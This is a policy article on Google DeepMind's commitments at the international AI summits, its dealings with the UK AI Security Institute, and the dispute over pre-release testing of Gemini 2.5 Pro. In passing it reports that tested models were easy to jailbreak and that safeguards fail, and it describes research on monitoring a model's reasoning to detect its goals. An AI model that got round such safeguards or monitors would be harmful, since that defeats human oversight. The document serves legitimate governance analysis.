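# Google at the Bletchley Park and Paris AI summits

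## The summits, the UK testing institute and Google's representatives

Four international summits on artificial intelligence have been held since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Google and its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind, took part in the first and third. At Bletchley Park, developers agreed to let governments test new AI models before release. In Paris, Google's chief executive urged the audience not to miss out on the technology. The promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Google sells its own under the name Gemini. The promises were all voluntary and no regulator enforces them, so anyone checking whether Google kept one must rely mostly on its wording and the public record.

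Alphabet, a listed company based in Mountain View, California, is Google's parent. Google formed its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in April 2023 by merging Google Brain, its own research team, with DeepMind, a London start-up it had bought in 2014. At the time of the two summits, Sundar Pichai was chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was chief executive of Google DeepMind and reported to Pichai. Kent Walker was president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet, a post that covers the company's legal work and its dealings with governments.

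### The four summits

The UK convened the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its stated purpose was to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The main outcome was a joint statement by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and assigned the developers of such models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Only governments endorsed the statement, and they did no more than "encourage" companies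 to be open about their plans. The companies made their own undertaking on the second day, in a separate session on safety testing. The UK government recorded that several participants thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course".

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and Google DeepMind attended (Jackson 2024, *AI Seoul Summit*). Some press reports wrongly date the summit, and Google's pledge there, to February 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI, and treated safety as one goal alongside innovation and inclusivity (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024, Australian government copy). The more important result for Google was a set of company pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the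 "Seoul commitments").

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and the title no longer included the word "safety" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). According to the closing statement (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the participants wanted to advance the public interest and narrow the digital gap between countries. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed it. They gave safety one short paragraph, in which they praised the two earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Companies had agreed in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but the signatories did not mention which companies had done so.

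The UK and the United States refused to sign the statement, apparently for different reasons. A UK government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). US Vice President JD Vance, speaking at the summit before the refusal became public, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Downing Street denied that the UK was following the US. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on AI and data, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the UK government would disagree with.

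The mood had changed among companies too. Axios reported in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* that Pichai was among the technology leaders who called for faster progress in their speeches. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, said the Paris summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously.

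India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It aimed to spread the benefits of AI more widely, and 88 countries and international organisations at first endorsed the closing declaration, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. This time the UK and the United States both joined. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, contains the words "secure" and "trustworthy" but never "safety", and in it the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Frontier companies made two new voluntary commitments at the summit, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. Neither commitment covers dangerous capabilities or testing before release. Nolan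 quoted Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, who said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

### What Google signed in Seoul

Google was one of the first sixteen companies to agree to the Seoul commitments. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Three of the pledges matter most for judging Google's later conduct.

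Companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" apply only to the training stage, so the duty to assess before deployment has no such exception. The commitment on external testing, meaning safety tests by people outside the developer, is weaker. Companies "should" consider the results of evaluations by independent firms or governments "as appropriate". A developer that assessed a model entirely with its own staff could plausibly argue that it had kept this pledge.

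The companies also promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. In it, each company must set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and say what it will do when a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model. Google DeepMind's version is the Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities in its models.

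In the last of the three, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply without involving any government. But a company that didn't say whether a government had tested its model would have trouble showing that it had complied. Google's critics relied on this commitment to explain in the 2025 dispute over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

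Another clause softens the duty by letting companies withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or if it would expose commercial secrets to an extent that outweighs the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". How much this requires is open to argument, and Belfield (2025) discusses the question in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*

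The commitments define a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States government, even though Google DeepMind works from London. The commitments therefore do not by themselves entitle the UK government to anything from Google. British testers are only one of the other outside bodies that the company may choose to involve.

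### The UK institute

The British testing body began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team. On 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, still chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The institute would test new frontier models "before and after they are released", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and its first task was to set up a way to test the models that developers expected to launch in 2024. The government wanted to stop AI developers from "marking their own homework". Hassabis welcomed the launch in the same announcement and said that governments, industry and civil society would have to develop robust safety tests together.

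On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The UK government also added a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

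The UK AI Security Institute is large for a body of this kind, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, by its own figures. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report pools results and deliberately avoids comparing developers, so it is a poor guide to how any Google model performed.

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the goodwill of the laboratories. The Reuters reporter Sandle wrote in August 2026 that Google is among the companies that give it pre-deployment access under voluntary agreements. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee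 access to new models before release", or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Pressure to change this grew in 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator with powers to compel access and set conditions for release, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but would not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By 12 October the government was promising to look at AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

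A week later the government tabled an amendment, and accounts of it differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, with sanctions for those that refuse. If Smith is right, the clause could come close to a power to demand a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee does not seem to have thought the matter settled, since on 18 November, a month after the amendment was tabled, it still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten "critical gaps" in the UK's arrangements.

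### What pre-deployment access can consist of

Pre-deployment access means letting an outside body test a model before the public can use it. The term doesn't specify what the testers receive, so two companies could both truthfully claim to have given such access even if one gave far more than the other.

In the simplest form, testers use the model through an interface, sending requests and reading its answers much as a paying customer would. This is enough to run question sets, give the model practical tasks and try to get around its safeguards. But if a tester asks for help with a dangerous pathogen and the model declines, the tester learns only that the safeguard held on that attempt, not whether the model could have given useful help. That ability matters because safeguards fail. The UK AI Security Institute reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, although of two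 models released six months apart, one took experts about 40 times as much effort to break as the other.

A developer can avoid the ambiguity by giving testers a version without safeguards, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. Testers can then measure what the model can do, and so what a criminal might get from it if the safeguards failed. To judge the safeguards themselves, testers need the version the public will get, with its filters in place. If the developer is still adjusting those filters in the last days before launch, the version tested may differ slightly from the product.

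Internal documents also help outside testers, who can use a developer's own test results to focus on known weak spots instead of rediscovering them. Testers can also check whether the company's public summary of its safety tests (usually part of a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model) matches what its staff found. Details of the training data help too, because a model that has already seen the test questions will score too well on them. Some developers have given outside testers extensive access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (October 2025) describes work by Anthropic and OpenAI with the UK institute and its American counterpart, and mentions an earlier update from the institute about "deep system access" that developers had provided.

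Testing also takes time. A computer can mark a set of questions quickly, but the institute also runs studies in which people attempt a task with a model's help, to measure how much difference it makes. Recruiting and observing those people is slow. Even automated tests take some care, because a model's score depends on the software around it, such as the tools that let it search the web or run code. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in late 2024, the best such software raised the average success rate on one set of programming problems by almost 40 per cent over a basic set-up. Testers with only a few days will probably use something close to the basic set-up, and their results would then understate what users can get out of the model a few months later. The institute accepts that even its regular work may underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

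The timing of the testers' report also matters. If they report a serious problem three weeks before launch, the company has a chance to fix it or delay the release. A company that hears of it the night before must either ignore it or cancel the launch, and once the model is public, the testers can only help limit the damage.

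## What Google submitted and agreed to at Bletchley Park

### The written submission

In September 2023 the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI developers how they kept frontier models safe. Google DeepMind was one of seven companies that published an answer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the publication on 27 October, five days before the summit opened, in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023).

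Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) has nine chapters, the last of which lists beneficial uses such as protein research and weather forecasting. The company divided its safety practices into those "already embedded across our entire organisation" and those it was "currently building or exploring" for models more capable than any it had released. It thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to need these newer methods. The distinction matters for holding Google to the document, because only the first group consists of things the company said it was doing.

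The existing practices were mostly internal reviews. A council of senior Google DeepMind leaders, which had met regularly for more than five years, recommended whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. A dedicated team wrote an ethics and safety assessment of any model that might pose risks, and revised it during development. Internal red teams attacked the company's leading models to find weaknesses. The company also tested its language models for unsafe content and fairness, and had published model cards for several models, including PaLM and Gopher. All this came under Google's AI Principles, which at the time ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The company rewrote the principles in 2025.

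The most ambitious idea in the second group was a system for sorting models into risk categories, each with its own recommended safeguards. Before training, staff would give a new model a provisional category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models already in the system, allowing some margin for error. During training, they would check that the model was not doing much better than predicted, and models in some categories might need safeguards then too. After training, the safeguards for the provisional category would apply. A team that wanted to loosen them would have to ask an expert committee, which would review test results and other evidence and could change the category.

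The company's current processes would be enough for the lowest-risk models. For riskier ones, Google DeepMind might guard the model's files more strictly, track deployments so that it could reverse them, and make disclosures to "appropriate stakeholders", who may or may not include governments.

The default is sensible because a model that is expected to be powerful starts under heavy restrictions, and somebody has to justify lifting them. Its weakness is that it relies on a forecast. Elsewhere in the document, Google DeepMind acknowledged that new abilities are often hard to predict before training and that developers sometimes discover them only after release. A model could perform about as well as predicted overall and still have a dangerous skill that nobody foresaw.

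To find such skills, the company was working on tests for four dangerous capabilities: biosecurity (whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance), cybersecurity (whether it could help with attacks or carry them out), persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" (roughly, whether it could copy itself and keep itself running without human help). The company was "currently scoping" these tests and thought they "may be appropriate for our future model launches", but did not commit to running them on its next model.

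The passages on outside access are the most relevant to what happened at the summit. Google DeepMind wrote that it was providing "structured access to one of our leading models", and that it was working with the Frontier AI Taskforce, the UK institute's forerunner, on access for "selected researchers". Structured access usually means that outsiders can use a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy of it. The company described the arrangement as already under way, so it counts as an existing practice. But the description did not include the names of the model or the researchers, and access to one model in 2023 is not evidence of access to later models or of testing before release.

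Google DeepMind also cautioned, with good reason, that evaluations "should not be relied on as a failsafe". Capabilities can rise quickly. Developers may start aiming at the tests, which makes a good score less meaningful. Some tests face practical and legal obstacles in realistic settings such as a biology laboratory. Someone also has to decide what score makes a model "safe enough", which the company called a normative decision that people must make "in a legitimate way". This supports giving outsiders a say, since a company that sets its own pass mark is deciding how much risk everyone else should bear.

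### Who went for Google, and what Hassabis argued

The UK government's official attendee list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has separate entries for Google and Google DeepMind but does not name individuals. Hassabis attended for Google DeepMind. *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a post on the law firm blog Discerning Data, lists him among the industry leaders present.

It is less clear who attended for Google itself. James Manyika, its senior vice president of research, technology and society, spoke for the company in the press that week. The academic Gina Neff (2023) wrote in *AI Safety Summit Diary* that she heard Manyika and Donelan give speeches at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit. Neither source reports that he was at Bletchley Park.

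Hassabis had been arguing publicly for oversight since the previous week. In Toronto on 24 October he warned against the Silicon Valley habit of "moving fast and breaking things and then fixing them afterwards", according to the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023). His best-known remarks of the period appeared in the next day's print edition of The Guardian, in Milmo's interview *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023). Hassabis argued that governments had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and that the world "can't afford the same delay with AI". He didn't think the systems of the day were dangerous, but thought the next few generations might be, once they could plan and remember.

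Hassabis wanted international bodies to be set up in stages. The first would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and publishes reports. Later he hoped for a shared safety laboratory modelled on Cern, the European physics centre, and then "maybe", "one day", an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Only the last of these, which he was least definite about, could check up on a company like Google. By July 2026 he was more insistent and called for a US-led watchdog with rules for all frontier models, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

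In the same Guardian interview, Hassabis imagined models earning a safety "Kitemark", the British mark of product quality, by passing 1,000 or even 10,000 tests. Two days later, his company warned about relying on evaluations, which is somewhat at odds with that idea.

Some people in the industry thought this campaign was self-serving. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" that would leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta gave its models away and strict rules might have stopped it. Hassabis replied on the eve of the summit in an interview published by NBC Chicago as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, and said he worried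 about present harms such as deepfakes and bias as well as misuse and loss of control. He also favoured including China, saying "we have to talk to everyone at this stage".

The UK government's announcement of the new institute, on the summit's last day, listed Google DeepMind among those "agreeing to partner with the institute". In the same announcement, Hassabis said he was "excited to see" the institute launch but did not offer models, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said they looked forward to working with it. This difference in wording may mean little, since these were press quotes.

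### The chair's statement, clause by clause

As chair, the UK government published the outcome of the 2 November session on testing in *Safety Testing* (2023), which is unsigned. Its opening clause lists ten countries, the European Union, and ten company names as participants, with Google and Google DeepMind counted separately. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is not on the list.

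These participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models. "Recognised" is the main verb the document applies to Google, and a company can recognise that something is important and still decline to do it. The next clause adds a "shared objective" of supporting public trust through more testing and research.

The participants agreed that it was critical to rigorously assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed", but did not specify who should do this. They gave developers the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". This is the closest the text comes to placing a duty on Google, and Google could fulfil it with its own staff.

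Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models "developed within their countries", subject to local law. In 2023 British law gave the government no power to demand a model, but under the Bletchley wording the UK could argue that a model built partly in London by Google DeepMind was developed in Britain. The Seoul commitments would later direct Google to the US government.

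Most of the rest concerns governments alone. They planned to invest in their own testing capability "depending on their circumstances", to share results with countries where a model would be in use, and to work towards common standards "in due course". Near the end, all participants, including the companies, "highlighted the mutual benefit" of collaborating on external evaluation before deployment and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice.

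No company agrees in the text to hand over a model. The text sets no deadline, does not define access, and provides no consequence for a developer that refuses.

### A promise or a principle

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, described the outcome in much stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" and would jointly test new models for safety before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The chair's statement mentions no such agreement. Either the companies agreed to something outside the published text, or Sunak was interpreting that text generously.

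The best evidence for a promise came a week later, in the technology department's written statement to Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The department said that the companies had agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing". It also welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow the institute to test frontier models before deployment. Ministers are supposed to be accurate when they inform Parliament, so this is stronger evidence than a line in a closing speech. Google does not seem to have disputed the description in public, though a company has little reason to contradict a government that is praising it.

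Much of the press also reported a promise of access. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* named Google's DeepMind among the companies that had agreed to "deepen access", and RNA News' *Top tech firms to let governments vet AI tools* carried a report that DeepMind and others would let regulators test their latest products before release. Both accounts came from Sunak's announcement, so they are not independent evidence of the promise.

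Sunak told the audience that the partnership rested on "a series of principles" about shared responsibilities. The Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reported agreement "on the principle" that models should undergo rigorous assessment. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding, while Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* called it "currently voluntary". LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) quoted Sunak as saying that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary at some point, but that he preferred to move quickly without laws.

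Google DeepMind's own account weakly supports the same conclusion. Before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind (2024) credited Bletchley Park with "concrete international action" and gave as examples the Declaration, the new safety institutes and the international scientific report. The examples did not include an agreement to submit models for testing, though the list may not be complete.

The public record shows that Google endorsed the principle of testing before release, in a document that imposed no duty to provide a model. The government maintained that companies had promised more. It may well have been right, since ministers met the companies in person and could have obtained spoken assurances. But the statement to Parliament refers only to "companies in attendance", without naming Google, and no published text sets out what any of them promised. Critics who accuse Google of breaking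 a Bletchley promise are therefore relying on the government's account. Google can point to the chair's statement, but it would then have to explain why it let the prime minister announce a larger commitment.

### The complaint that the summit served large companies

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, told Sunak in an open letter that it was a "missed opportunity". They objected to a "closed door event" about remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" (Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, 2023). They wrote that people were already losing jobs to algorithms and that a handful of companies were capturing "even more power and influence". Damini Satija of Amnesty International said the agenda "clearly favours interests of the tech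 industry" (Amnesty International, *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms*, 2023).

The guest list partly supports them. UKTN (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States, and classed 18 of the 34 technology companies as large and established. Google was especially well represented, with places for itself, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had launched that year with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list included no trade unions, but it did include more than 40 academic and civil-society bodies, among them Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which had both supported the letter.

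Some of the sharpest criticism came from officials at the summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, thought the companies' presentations of their safety policies sounded "a bit like school kids marking their own homework" and did not want voluntary commitments to be "the endgame". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises discussions from the first day. One, chaired by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, ended with a warning to "beware of the concentration of power we have seen with the internet". Donelan's group concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and could not replace government standards and regulation.

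The government defended the guest list and the agenda. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, told UKTN that the small venue was a "downside of Bletchley Park" but had brought "focus and discipline" to the guest list. In its statement to Parliament, the technology department cited feedback from hundreds of British stakeholders and a public dialogue before the event, and said that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said that the companies had faced "tough questions" in private.

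The government offered much less on the companies' power. Its main reply was the testing plan, which it presented as a move away from letting companies alone judge whether their models were safe. Sunak had already declined to rush to legislate. In a 26 October speech, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand, and promised to build expertise inside government first. Without legislation, the new institute would have to start work with whatever access Google and the other developers chose to give it.

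## How the UK institute got access to Google's models

### The promise of June 2023

In June 2023, almost five months before the Bletchley Park summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in his opening speech at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", according to Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

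The promise was for early or priority access, so either would fulfil it. Early access presumably means access before the public, but priority access could mean only that British researchers come ahead of other researchers, perhaps after launch. Morrison reported that only Anthropic replied when the three companies were asked how the arrangement would work. Hassabis called for "exceptional care" at the same event, but the remarks Morrison quoted do not mention access. As with the testing statement at Bletchley Park, the strongest version of the promise came from the prime minister, not Google.

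Neither Google nor the institute seems to have published a list of the Gemini models the institute received, so this history relies on scattered statements, mostly from Google.

| Model | Public release | When the institute got it | Who says so | What Google published on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Gemini models | From December 2023 | Unknown | Google, in general terms | No account of the institute's tests |
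| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | After release, date unknown | Google | Short model card on 16 April, fuller document on 28 April |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Apparently before release, date unknown | An MP's question; the government will not comment | Safety report the same month, outside testers unnamed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted release on 30 September 2026 | Not established | No confirmation | Safety report in October 2026 |

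### The first Gemini models

Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, a month after the institute opened. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) states that the company has worked with the institute "since its inception in November 2023 to test our most capable models". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, also reports that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini. Neither account gives model versions or dates of access, or makes clear whether the institute had the models before the public did.

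The UK AI Security Institute's own publications don't establish whether its early tests included Google's models. The institute had begun "pre-deployment testing of advanced AI systems" by 5 February 2024, but its summary of its progress report does not identify the developers. An early set of results, apparently from May 2024, covered five models called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. All five were easy to jailbreak, meaning that simple tricks could bypass their safeguards. The public can't tell which of the five, if any, was a Gemini model.

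The institute later began to name some of the models it tested. In November and December 2024 it published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had carried out with its American counterpart before the models were deployed. By October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had also published work on several later models from those two companies and on the Chinese model Kimi K3. No title or summary on its list of posts names a Gemini model, which makes Google the exception among the three companies in Sunak's 2023 announcement. Gemini may well appear in studies that cover several models, such as a test of seven models on simulated cyber-attacks. Google may have asked for confidentiality or given less access, or the institute may simply have chosen to write up other models.

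### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" release. It claimed that the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but it published no safety report. Within days it opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. TIME later reported that Google had explained on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

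On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", which included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had not published one. Nolan and Kahn wrote that the company also had not answered questions about whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes.

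The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It was short (six pages by Fortune's count, eight by TIME's) and covered safety tests only briefly. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. It concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, says in its briefing *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google published more technical material up to June, still without naming the testers or saying whether governments had taken part.

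On 29 August the group's British branch published an open letter to Hassabis, signed by 60 parliamentarians. There are now 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories wanted Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for future safety reports. They also asked it to name the outside testers of every model and say when the testing took place.

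In reply, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments", and said that the UK institute and other outside testers check its models for safety and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March. The letter does not mention this timing, which is central to the dispute. The signatories had complained that Google would not say whether the institute was involved.

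Google did not say how long after the release the institute got the model. If the testers got it within a few days, they could perhaps have influenced the final version, since Google was still revising the model, but by the summer it was finished.

#### Google's defence and the Seoul wording

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google released "experimental" models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when the production version launched. She said it had already run the safety tests. A company that expects to change a model within weeks may reasonably want to write its report on the version it keeps. But a release to hundreds of millions of people is hardly limited, and an experimental model can help someone with a cyber-attack as easily as a finished one can. The Seoul duty to assess risks before deployment also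 has no exception for experiments.

But Google doesn't need the label to defend itself on testing. If its staff did run the tests before 25 March, it probably kept the pledge to assess risks. The pledge is looser on outside testing, and the UK is not Google's home government, so giving the UK institute the model late, or never, would not by itself break it. Even PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of this commitment. Outsiders can't check the order of events. A report published five weeks after launch is consistent with finished tests and slow writing, but also with some of the tests still running.

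The criticism that Google's report was late is weakened by the transparency pledges' lack of a publication deadline. Other companies were also slow. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that February, and by the time of the letter xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because its laboratory is in London.

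Google did worst on its pledge to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. It left direct questions unanswered in April, named no outside testers in its reports that spring, and gave an explanation only at the end of August, when the letter came out. The commitments let a company withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive information, but Google does not seem to have relied on that exception, and the fact that it named the testers in August suggests that the names were never very sensitive. Google seems to have failed to keep this pledge for five months and then kept it in part. Nolan and Kahn pointed to another promise, Google's 2023 commitment at the White House to publish safety reports on all major new models, which also lacked a clear deadline.

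#### Whether public release is the right moment

Some AI safety commentators did not defend Google's secrecy but thought the letter asked for a report at the wrong time. They thought most of the risk comes from use inside the company. Staff may use a new model to write software or do AI research well before customers see it, and if the model behaves badly or someone steals it during that period, a report published at the public launch would come too late. They also worried that a launch-day deadline would make safety staff rush their tests, and thought a report within a month might be better.

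This argument is a good criticism of the Seoul commitments, which say little about internal use, but a weaker defence of Google. Google had promised to assess its models before deployment and to explain who helped, and it could have done both without waiting for better rules. The launch date also matters for some kinds of misuse, such as hacking, because a criminal who wants a model's help usually has to wait until the public can use it.

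### Gemini 3 Pro

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, releasing it and publishing a safety report in the same month, November 2025. The UK institute apparently had the model before the public did, though the evidence for this comes from an MP's question, not from the government.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has much more on external testing than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. The outside groups used their own methods, and Google took their findings into account when it decided that the model had not reached any of its thresholds for severe risk. According to Google's summary, the testers found that on chemical and biological weapons the model might save time for people with technical training but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less. Google also reports that they rated the model's potential for misuse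 on radiological and nuclear risks "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

In its November safety report, Google described the testers of Gemini 3 only as "specialist independent groups". It named Panoplia Laboratories, but for a trial that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to study whether AI models help novices with biological laboratory work. In a December blog post, Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3. It is hard to see why Google could not have included those names in the safety report.

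The outside groups also tested "a similar earlier version" rather than the model Google released. Google concluded from its own evaluations that the released model was not materially more capable. Some gap between the two versions is almost unavoidable if testers are to have enough time, but it makes the assurance about the released model depend on Google's judgement of how much had changed. A reader can't check that judgement without knowing the date of the earlier version.

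In a written question, an MP assumed that the institute had tested Gemini 3 before deployment and asked whether it had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He neither confirmed nor corrected the assumption about Gemini 3. He did say that the institute aims to publish results where it can. It had already done so for named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the sensitivities evidently don't rule out disclosure in every case.

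### The memorandum of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 the government published an agreement with Google DeepMind, signed by Hassabis and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" as part of joint research on safety, security and society's resilience. The two will also share more technical information, including on signs that AI progress is accelerating.

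The main addition is joint research, which Isaac and Larter described as a move beyond testing, with shared data and joint publications. One project is on ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may show the model's goal. Others cover models that affect people's wellbeing even when they follow instructions correctly, and how AI might change the labour market. The joint work could give the institute a closer view of Google's systems than a short test before launch.

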